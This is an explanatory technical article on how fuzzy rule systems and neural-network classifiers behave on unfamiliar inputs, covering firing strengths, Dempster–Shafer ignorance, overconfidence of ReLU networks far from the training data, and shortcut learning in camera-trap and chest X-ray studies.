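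The inputs 6.7 and 20 have the same weights, split evenly between A and B. Input 6.7 is ambiguous because both rules fit it moderately well, while 20 is unfamiliar. Their raw firing strengths differ by a factor of more than 60,000, so checking the strengths before the division would easily separate the two inputs. MathWorks documents an option that returns these strengths along with the output, but a program that reads only the output cannot make this check.

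The division does keep the output bounded if each rule's output is a constant, because a weighted average always stays within the range of the values it combines. The fan with constant speeds always runs between 20% and 80%. TSK rules with linear formulas have no such limit. If the "warm" rule set the speed to 80% plus 4 percentage points for every degree above 25 °C, and its set were Gaussian, the computed speed at 45 °C would be about 160%. Without the division, as in many radial basis function networks, the combined output of rules with constant outputs would instead fade towards zero.

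### The effect of many inputs

Cui and colleagues studied what happens to Gaussian rules as the number of inputs grows. In their example, a system with few inputs has three rules with Z values of −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3. These give weights of 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so all three rules contribute. Each additional input adds a term to every Z, which might make the values −10, −50 and −30. The weights are then practically 1, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a single rule determines the answer.

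They confirmed this on artificial data with 5 to 2,000 input variables, counting a rule as fired if its weight exceeded 0.0001. With widths near 1, the number of fired rules fell rapidly as the number of input variables grew, and adding rules beyond some point did not raise it. The blending between rules that makes fuzzy systems attractive had largely disappeared, even on inputs from the training distribution.

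The raw firing strength is also harder to interpret when there are many inputs. If each of the 784 pixels in a small picture is one width from a rule's centre, an ordinary distance, the rule's firing strength is exp(−392), or about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. This is normal here, though it is far smaller than the 2 × 10⁻²² that clearly indicated an unfamiliar input in the one-input example. A threshold on the firing strength therefore has to depend on the number of inputs.

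Cui and colleagues propose replacing the sum in Z with an average, a method they call HTSK. For the picture above, this gives exp(−0.5), or 0.61, regardless of the number of pixels. They also tested LogTSK, an earlier method that makes each weight proportional to −1/Z. On 14 datasets with 10 to 4,955 features, the two methods had about the same average accuracy, and both did better than the other TSK versions.

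Higher accuracy on ordinary test data does not enable either method to recognise unfamiliar inputs. With one input, HTSK is identical to the ordinary formula, so it also gives B a weight near 1 at x = 30. With many inputs, the average can also hide one extreme reading. If 783 pixels match a rule perfectly and one is 20 widths away, the rule's averaged strength is still 0.77. LogTSK gives less extreme weights in the two-rule example with equal widths. B's weight is 0.69 at x = 30 and moves towards 0.5 farther out. But LogTSK also splits the weight evenly at x = 5, so the weights alone cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one.

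### Why small controllers work reliably

A controller with one to three inputs avoids most of these problems because its designer usually knows the physical range of each input and can cover all of it with overlapping sets. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for the Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (Hostetter and Chi, 2025) describes a formal version of this coverage requirement, called ε-completeness, in which every value of each input must belong to at least one fuzzy set to a degree greater than ε. If ε is 0.5, the original fan controller meets the requirement between 7.5 °C and 32.5 °C. Outside that range it may still return an answer, but its designer knows that the answer depends on a weak match.

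With two inputs, an engineer can also plot the output for every combination and look for jumps or flat regions. This can reveal gaps that an ε-completeness check misses, because that check covers only one variable at a time. Suppose a rule base has one rule for "hot and low pressure" and another for "cold and high pressure". High temperature and high pressure each match a set, but the two together may not fire any rule.

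Full coverage becomes impractical as inputs are added. Li, Qu and colleagues divided each of their two inputs into seven fuzzy sets, which gave 7 × 7 = 49 rules. Three inputs would need 343 rules, and ten would need about 282 million. *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures* (2026) concludes that this growth makes pure fuzzy systems unsuitable for tasks such as image classification. In larger systems, rules are often placed around clusters of training examples instead. This keeps the number of rules manageable, but they fit well only near the training data, and Gaussian sets hide the gaps between the rules.

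Engineers still design small fuzzy controllers for modern equipment. *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry* (2026) describes one with three inputs that turns a drone towards its target. A version with hand-designed fuzzy outputs chose the correct side slightly more often, while a TSK version with outputs fitted to data followed the correct angle more closely. But the test frames came from random splits of one dataset, so these results show only how the controllers handle familiar situations.

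Feedback also corrects small errors within minutes. If the fan runs slightly too fast, the room cools, the next reading is lower and the controller slows the fan down. A classifier that mislabels a single picture gets no second reading. But neither feedback nor coverage protects against a problem the inputs do not measure. A thermometer stuck at 22 °C gives a familiar reading, so the fan keeps running at 56% however hot the room becomes.

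### Fuzzy systems that report ignorance

Some recent systems use Dempster–Shafer theory to keep the information that the weighted average discards. The theory is a method of combining evidence that allows part of the belief to remain unassigned to any class. *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata, 2025) adds an "I don't know" share to the output of a fuzzy classifier, which is larger where training examples are sparse. On 30 datasets, the method had significantly better test scores than two conventional ways of combining the rules. Those scores measure classification on ordinary test examples, so they do not establish how well the new share identifies unfamiliar inputs.

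If a feature is missing, the underlying classifier gives it a membership degree of 1 in every set, so the missing value counts as a perfect match rather than a reason for caution. In the fan example, a failed thermometer would make both rules fire fully, and the fan would run at 50%.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, build the unassigned belief directly from firing strengths. If a rule fires at strength φ, it distributes φ among the classes and assigns the remaining 1 − φ to ignorance. Dempster's rule then combines the evidence from all the active rules. For two rules that support different classes with strengths a and b, the three shares before rescaling are:

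- first class: a(1 − b)
- second class: b(1 − a)
- ignorance: (1 − a)(1 − b)

Dividing each by their total makes them sum to 1. The table shows the result for the original fan rules, with "cool" and "warm" as classes.

| Temperature | Weight of "warm" in the average | Belief in "cool" | Belief in "warm" | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 22 °C | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
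| 39 °C | 1.00 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 45 °C | undefined | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

39 °C looks like the clearest case if judged by the ordinary weight, but the ignorance column shows how little evidence supports this. The system can also return a set of classes, keeping each class whose belief trails the leading class's by no more than the ignorance. At 22 °C it would keep only "warm". At 20 °C and 39 °C it would keep both classes, which counts as abstaining, but the amount of ignorance still shows whether it abstained because the input was ambiguous or because it matched the rules poorly.

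For this to work, the firing strengths have to fall when an input is unfamiliar. The outermost sets in a fuzzy decision tree normally continue forever, like "hot" in the IEC draft, so a distant input would fire a rule at full strength and no belief would go to ignorance. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez therefore make each membership fall to zero just outside the range of that rule's training data. They prove that all the belief goes to ignorance if no rule fires.

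Ignorance also depends on how many rules the system combines, because Dempster's rule treats them as independent evidence. If ten rules support the same class and each fires at 0.2, the remaining ignorance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. That is reasonable for ten separate sources, but not for ten rules that use the same features. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found that combining all the nodes of a deep tree reduced ignorance to nearly zero, so they combine only the final nodes.

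Even then, an unfamiliar input can stay inside the training range of every feature that the rules test. A new species of bird might have an ordinary size and colour but an unusual beak. The method therefore also records the typical values of features that a rule does not use and measures how far a new input departs from them, which lets it identify the unusual features.

On tables of data containing unfamiliar inputs that resembled the training data, the method scored 77.7, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. This means it rated a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one in about 78% of pairs. The best specialised detector scored practically the same, at 77.4. For photographs, a neural network first converted each picture into human-named attributes, such as those of a bird, and the fuzzy rules processed only those attributes. If the network misread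 an attribute, the rules would process it as if it were correct.

Hostetter and Chi's program extends a fuzzy system when its coverage is poor. It records the mean and spread of input values that fail the ε-completeness test and, after enough examples, adds a new fuzzy set centred on that mean. Training then determines which rules should use the set. The program waits for enough examples because frequent additions made the rules unstable in early experiments, and because the delay helps to filter out noise. The new set covers the unfamiliar values immediately, but the system still has to learn the right response to them. Hostetter and Chi's system could do this by trial and error because they trained it in the video game *DOOM*.

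Some fuzzy systems estimate uncertainty but cannot recognise unfamiliar inputs. *KANFIS* (2026) uses type-2 fuzzy sets, which give each value a range of membership degrees, to capture aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if the width of a Gaussian set can be anything from 1.5 to 2.5, a value 2 units from the centre has a degree between 0.41 and 0.73. At 20 units, every degree is below 10⁻¹³, so the range almost disappears even though the input is much less familiar.

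## Neural-network confidence far from the training data

Interpolation means predicting between known examples, and extrapolation means predicting beyond them. For a network trained on room temperatures from 15 °C to 25 °C, an input of 22 °C requires interpolation and one of 45 °C requires extrapolation. The boundary is obvious with a single input variable, but researchers disagree about where it lies and whether it matters when the input is an image with thousands of pixels.

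### Interpolation in many dimensions

Under the usual general definition, a prediction counts as interpolation if the input lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. For dots on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that neural networks almost never interpolate by this definition. They cite a theorem that if points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions and d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier points unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, and the training set contains only 50,000 pictures.

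Real pictures are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured how many test pictures fall inside the hull. They randomly chose 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 internal features of a network trained on ImageNet. The share of ImageNet test pictures inside the training hull was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. They concluded that being inside the hull has little to do with accuracy, since networks classify these test pictures well.

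The hull can be a poor guide because a point inside it can be farther from the training examples than a point outside it. For example, if there is a training example at every degree around a circle of radius 1, a new point on the circle at 0.5° is outside the hull by only 0.00004 and has a close neighbour on either side, but the definition classes it as extrapolation. The definition classes the centre of the circle as interpolation because it is inside the hull, although it is a full radius away from every example.

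Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, makes a similar argument and tests it on networks that classify CIFAR-10 pictures or MNIST handwritten digits. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct data, reduced the 128 features in each classifier's last hidden layer to a few numbers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in this smaller space nearly all the test pictures lay inside the hull. With 16 numbers, only about half did. The distance to the nearest training example then predicted errors more reliably than whether a picture was inside the hull.

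The two sides agree on the geometry but measure it in different spaces, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both are probably right. An input's distance from the training data is more informative than whether it lies outside the data's convex hull. *Deep Learning Generalization, Extrapolation, and Over-parameterization* (2022) notes that random points in CIFAR-10's pixel space lie much farther outside the hull than the test images do.

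The direction in which an input differs from the training data also matters. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "hyperpolation" for predictions at points outside the subspace that contains the training data. For example, if every training picture is grey, a coloured picture lies outside that subspace, but a brighter grey one does not.

### Why a ReLU network becomes certain

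Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, t), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost any input x, such a classifier's confidence on αx tends to 1 as the number α grows. Increasing α moves the input along a straight ray away from the origin.

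The proof starts from the fact that each unit is either on, passing its value through, or off, outputting zero. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so each logit is a linear formula in the inputs. The finitely many patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own formulas. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one never re-enters it, and after finitely many crossings the ray stays in a single region.

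In that last region, the logit of class k at the point αx is

α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is the class's list of weights in that region, v_k · x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and a_k is a constant. If class j has the largest weighted sum, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. Softmax turns an ever larger lead into a probability ever closer to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights v in any region. "Almost any" input excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest weighted sum. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, because a normally trained network is unlikely to violate it, and the theorem would still apply outside the region where a violation occurred.

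A network with one input, x, and two classes, whose logits are max(0, x) and max(0, −x), shows the effect. At x = 1 the logits are 1 and 0, so the confidence is 0.73. At x = 5 they are 5 and 0, and the confidence rises to 0.993. As with the two bell-curve classes, this confidence does not show whether the input belongs to either class.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident networks, divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 10, the confidence at x = 5 falls from 0.993 to 0.62, but it is back at 0.993 by x = 50. The confidence at x = 1, a familiar input, also falls, to 0.52. A larger T only means that high confidence returns farther from the training data. Rejecting answers below a confidence threshold fails as well, because the confidence exceeds any threshold below 1 as x grows.

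The proof depends on the ReLU being piecewise linear, but smoother units can behave similarly. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) examines a network of GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and reports that its output grew without limit on both sides. A single GELU grows on one side and flattens towards zero on the other, so the network perhaps grew on both because it contains units that face in each direction.

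### Why a radial basis function network becomes unsure

A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from distances to the training examples. Each example contributes a bell-shaped bump that fades as the input moves away from it:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²)

Here x_l is a training example, α_kl is its weight for class k, and γ sets how quickly its bump fades. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero, and softmax turns equal logits into equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues proved that for K classes each probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest example satisfies

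r² ≥ (1/γ) log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes.

The ReLU network can be compared with a network whose logits are exp(−(x − 1)²) and exp(−(x + 1)²), with examples at 1 and −1. At x = 1 the confidence is again 0.73. At x = 5 both logits are below a millionth, and the confidence is 0.50. Here γ is 1 and A is 2, so the theorem guarantees a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 for any input at least 2.15 from both examples.

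| x | ReLU network | ReLU network, T = 10 | RBF network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.993 | 0.50 |

The RBF network's confidence falls as its bumps fade far from the training data, because softmax receives their heights directly. The weighted average of Gaussian fuzzy rules does not preserve this fading. The network's confidence still cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one, since it is 0.50 both at x = 0, which is ambiguous, and at x = 50, which is unfamiliar.

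### Measured confidence on images

The ReLU theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel brightness is bounded, usually between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. To see how networks behave within those bounds, they trained one on each of four datasets and recorded its average confidence on other images. These included noise, which they made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing random pixels, then smoothing the result.

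| Training pictures | Confidence on test pictures from the same dataset | Confidence on another dataset | Confidence on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.99 | 0.65 (clothing) | 0.46 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.98 | 0.73 (CIFAR-10) | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.95 | 0.80 (house numbers) | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects in 100 classes) | 0.75 | 0.57 (house numbers) | 0.61 |

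The networks were less confident on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones, but their confidence was still far higher than an even split among the classes would give, which is 0.10 for the first three and 0.01 for the last. The CIFAR-10 network was slightly more confident on noise than on house numbers, although noise looks even less like an animal or a vehicle.

A deliberate search can find inputs with higher confidence than these averages. Hein and colleagues altered the noise to raise the confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and the average reached 1.00 on all four networks. The altered pictures still looked like noise.

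They also tested the theorem's construction by multiplying random pictures by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for the MNIST network to 28 for the SVHN network. The results were no longer valid images, so they then moved every out-of-range pixel value to the nearest permitted one. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of these valid pictures still had a confidence above 95%. A factor of 28 would put about 96% of the values in a random picture at the maximum, so many of these pictures must have been almost uniformly white.

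### Drift towards a constant output

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant close to the best answer it could give without using the input. For an ordinary classifier, that answer is the list of class frequencies in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it is 0.1 for each class, so the network's confidence falls as its outputs drift towards it.

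Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of pictures and text, with changes such as blur, noise, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by different customers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the main network's average output tended to be to the constant. The customer-review result deserves some caution because they kept only reviews that the network had misclassified, which may have lowered its average confidence whether or not the reviews were unfamiliar.

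In Kang and colleagues' proposed explanation, the weights of a trained layer respond strongly to only a few directions in the space of features. Features of training pictures tend to lie along those directions, but features of unfamiliar pictures often lie partly outside them, so multiplying by the weights makes them smaller. This shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer, until the output depends mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set the features of a late layer to zero and left only the biases, the output closely matched the predicted constant. They saw similar patterns in the features with and without normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network.

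Some unusual inputs move a network's output away from the constant instead of towards it. Adversarial digits did this, and they produced larger features than ordinary digits. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces, blurring the photographs moved the output towards the constant, but adding random specks moved it away, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

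The constant is also not always a cautious answer. If 95% of the scans used to train a medical classifier were healthy, a network that drifted all the way to the constant would give every unfamiliar scan a 0.95 probability of being healthy. The designer can make the constant safer by changing what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction for naming any particular class is (1 − 4 × 9)/10 = −3.5. This is below the reward of 0 for declining, so a network that drifts towards the constant will decline. On four picture datasets, these networks declined more often as the pictures became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers never declined because they had no output for it.

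### How both findings can be true

The size of the features in a network's last layer can reconcile the two findings. Suppose two classes make up 60% and 40% of the training data, and the last layer's biases alone reproduce those frequencies. The more common class's logit is then 0.4 higher than the other's. Suppose also that the features of a typical training picture of that class add 4 to this lead. If an unfamiliar picture's features have the same direction but are s times as large, the lead becomes 4s + 0.4.

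| Size of features (s) | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.999996 |

The theorem of Hein and colleagues describes what happens as s grows without limit. Moving along a ray makes an input larger without changing its direction, which eventually makes the features grow. Kang and colleagues describe inputs that move s towards 0. Replacing a photograph with a sketch or adding noise keeps the pixels within their limits but changes the direction of the features, so the layers pass less of them on.

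The same network can barely respond to an unfamiliar input yet become almost certain when that input is scaled up. The networks in Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis have ReLUs and no biases before the last layer, so doubling every input value doubles the part of the output that depends on the input. If an unfamiliar input of length 1 contributes 0.01 to the output, the same input multiplied by 1,000 contributes 10, which is enough to make the network almost certain. Their analysis excludes this case by restricting inputs to a length of at most 1.

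The averages that Hein and colleagues measured are also consistent with a partial drift. Confidence fell from 0.95 on CIFAR-10's own pictures to 0.80 on house numbers, which is toward the constant but still far from 0.10. Partial drift may help rank pictures by familiarity but leave many unfamiliar ones with high confidence. Some pictures' features may also grow without this showing in the average. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict which kinds of unfamiliar input will cause the drift or how strong it will be. Anyone relying on the drift would have to measure the output, and preferably the size of the features, on the kinds of change they expect.

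### Training on noise and adding a class

Hein and colleagues tried to lower confidence by training on noise pictures as well as ordinary ones, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target on noise. A stronger version first altered each noise picture to make the network as confident as possible. This reduced the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers. On CIFAR-100 pictures, which resemble CIFAR-10's much more closely, average confidence stayed at 0.76. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed.

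The theorem still applies to these networks. Multiplying random pictures by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence, though the median factor needed rose from 8 to 45 for CIFAR-10. It did not change for CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure, which trains on real pictures from other sources, has the same limitation. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) shows a two-class example in which the confidence of a network trained this way first falls with distance from the data, then rises again much farther out.

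Adding a class for "none of these" does not solve the problem if its logit is linear like the others, because a known class's logit may grow faster. Rashid and colleagues instead make the extra logit a sum of the squared last-layer features, each multiplied by a positive weight, because a square eventually outgrows any linear function. They prove that the probability of a known class then can't tend to 1 as the input moves away from the data. They also prove that in a ReLU network, under a mild condition, the extra class has the highest probability far enough along almost every ray.

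In the example with logits max(0, x) and max(0, −x), suppose the extra logit is x² − 5. At x = 1, the extra class gets a probability of 0.005, and the first class stays at 0.73. At x = 3, the logits are 3, 0 and 4, so the extra class leads with 0.72. By x = 5, it has almost all the probability. In practice, the network learns the extra class's weights from a separate collection of unfamiliar pictures.

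The guarantee covers inputs whose features grow. If an unfamiliar picture makes the features shrink to zero, as Kang and colleagues often observed, the squares also become zero. In the example, the logits would then be 0, 0 and −5, and the extra class would get a probability of 0.003. For such pictures, the method depends on what the network learned from the separate collection.

### Normalisation and averaging over models

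Layer normalisation bounds the logits by rescaling a layer's values for each input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For example, it turns (1, 2, 3) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Rashid and colleagues point out that the values in later layers then stay bounded, so the confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalisation does not bound the logits, because it rescales with averages from the training data, which leaves a huge input huge.

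Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied networks that predict a number instead of a class. They proved that for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded for every input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. They also fitted small networks to a wave, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the ordinary networks continued in a straight line and the normalised ones soon levelled off. Levelling off was wrong for the straight line, so a bounded output can still be inaccurate.

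Bounded logits can still produce near certainty. Even if one class's lead is capped at 10, its confidence can reach 0.99995. Layer normalisation also discards information about size, because it turns (1,000, 2,000, 3,000) into the same values as (1, 2, 3). An extremely bright picture can therefore get the same confidence as an ordinary one.

Averaging over several models reduces overconfidence far from the training data only if the models disagree there. Suppose the logit of class A exceeds that of class B by s × x, where the slope s is uncertain and normally distributed with mean 2. As x grows, the model becomes nearly certain of A if s is positive and of B if s is negative, so the average probability of A approaches the probability that s is positive. That probability is 0.84 if the standard deviation of s is 2, 0.98 if it is 1, and practically 1 if it is 0.2. *On Uncertainty In Natural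 Language Processing* (2024) proves that the usual uncertainty measures, including those computed from several ReLU networks, approach fixed values as inputs move further from the data. Beyond some distance, moving an input even further away therefore hardly raises the measured uncertainty.

Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, apply this kind of averaging to a network that predicts the stage of a person's disease from a brain scan and a date, which has no upper limit. They prove that an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes overconfident about the distant future. Averaging over a range of plausible last-layer weights reduces this overconfidence. They trained on data from 2005 to 2008 and tested on 103 observations from 2016 to 2025. The averaged model did substantially better than the ordinary one, but the size of the improvement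 is uncertain because the test set was so small.

A network can also estimate separately how common an input's features were in training. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, estimates the density of the training data in the space of ReLU features. It cites a theorem that, under mild conditions, this density tends to zero along almost every ray, even as an ordinary classifier's confidence tends to 1. As with the squared features, the guarantee applies only at extreme distances. An unfamiliar input would still get a high density if its features were common in training.

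## Shortcuts, and why equally accurate models fail on different inputs

Developers normally test a classifier on pictures set aside from the same collection as the training pictures. A high score on this test doesn't show which cues the classifier uses. Two classifiers that use different cues can get the same score but fail on different unusual inputs.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. For example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a classifier can recognise cows partly by the grass. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave a commercial labelling service a picture of a cow in a pasture, and it returned "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal.

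### How training rewards a shortcut

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common, and has two cues. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the animal in 95% of the training pictures. The shape matches in only 90%, because some animals stand behind bushes or face the camera. Suppose errors in the two cues are independent.

Grass then multiplies the odds in favour of "cow" by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a cow-like shape multiplies them by 0.90/0.10 = 9. When both cues suggest a cow, the odds are 171 to 1. When a camel-like shape appears on grass, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of "cow", a probability of 0.68. The best classifier for this training distribution therefore classifies by the background whenever the cues conflict.

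Now reverse the backgrounds, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass.

| Cues used | Average training loss | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures | Accuracy with backgrounds reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.33 | 90% | 90% |
| Background only | 0.20 | 95% | 5% |
| Both | 0.12 | 95% | 5% |

Training lowers the loss, so it favours the classifier that uses both cues, and the ordinary test does not reveal any problem. The classifier's confidence gives little warning either. When the backgrounds are reversed, its average confidence falls only from 0.95 to 0.72, although 95% of its answers are wrong.

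A small change in the training data would have prevented the failure. If the background had matched in 85% of the pictures, it would have multiplied the odds by only 5.7, and the classifier would have followed the shape. Its accuracy would have been 90% with or without the reversal, making it safer than the original classifier but less accurate on the ordinary test.

Real networks can also pick up one cue because it is easier to learn than another. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the other two corners, so location and shape both predicted the label perfectly. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures from the same source could not show which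 of these three rules the network had learned. It had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere.

Nothing in the pictures made shape the right rule, but people had expected the network to use it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar surprise with rats that found their way through a maze by the smell of the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in wall colour, although rats have poor colour vision.

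Collecting more pictures from the same source doesn't remove a shortcut, because grass will still predict cows just as well. The design of the network can prevent some shortcuts, though. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network would not have learned the location rule, because it applies the same small filters to every part of a picture.

### Animals in new places

Beery and colleagues used pictures from camera traps to measure how much worse models do when the background changes. Biologists leave these cameras in the wild, where heat or motion sets them off. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest, labelled with 15 kinds of animal.

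They trained a network on pictures taken at ten of the places on even-numbered days and tested it on pictures taken there on odd-numbered days. They also tested it on pictures from nine other places, and used the remaining place to choose which saved version to test. Splitting by alternate days kept seasonal changes in vegetation out of the comparison.

| Pictures | Error at familiar places | Error at new places |
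|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The overall mix of animals was similar at the familiar and new places, so Beery and colleagues think it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping out most of the background cut the rise in error from 22 percentage points to 11, as expected if the network had been using the background. But error on cropped pictures still more than doubled from familiar to new places. The crops kept some background, and places also differed in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. The experiment therefore shows how much accuracy can fall at new places, but not how much of that fall came from a background shortcut.

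The cameras also take bursts of up to five frames, so a network gets several chances to identify the same animal. Even when the researchers counted a burst as correct if the network identified the animal in any of its frames, the error on cropped pictures rose from 5.5% to 12.1%.

This was a fairly mild test, because all 20 places were in one region with much the same animals. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region, where the backgrounds change and unfamiliar species appear. Researchers still use the 2018 pictures to test recognition across regions. For example, *WildIng* (2026) combines them with pictures from the African savanna.

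### X-rays from another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a shortcut that a person looking at the X-rays might never suspect. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and used X-rays from a group of Indiana hospitals as an outside test. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

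The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on the ones from Indiana. The first figure was inflated because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Simply ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray gave an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the same network on each source separately, knowing the source no longer helped, and the AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

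The network could easily have used this difference, since a similar network trained to identify the source of an X-ray was right for more than 99.9% of the pictures from these two sources. One clue was the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left and right, but most parts of the picture were enough on their own to identify the source. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its pictures with black and white inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went back and looked at the pictures.

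To test the explanation, they built training sets that differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each source. Every set had 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the same sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
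| 1% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because the researchers controlled the shortcut directly. The more strongly the source predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on the same sources, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. It is less certain that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana, because the Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the balanced network (0.65 to 0.82) and the one trained on pneumonia rates of 9.9% and 0.1% (0.55 to 0.73) overlap.

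A network with a misleading test score may also be no worse than the alternatives. In the original comparison, networks trained on only one source had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana. The network trained on both sources had the most inflated score on test data from those sources, but it also had the highest AUC in Indiana, although these intervals overlap too.

Testing at an outside hospital can't reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network that might learn to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by looking for the chest tube doctors use to treat it. The network would score well wherever doctors had already treated the patients, but it would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, likewise warn that good results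 on outside data do not prove that a system uses signs of disease. They found that recent COVID-19 detectors relied on confounding factors and failed at new hospitals.

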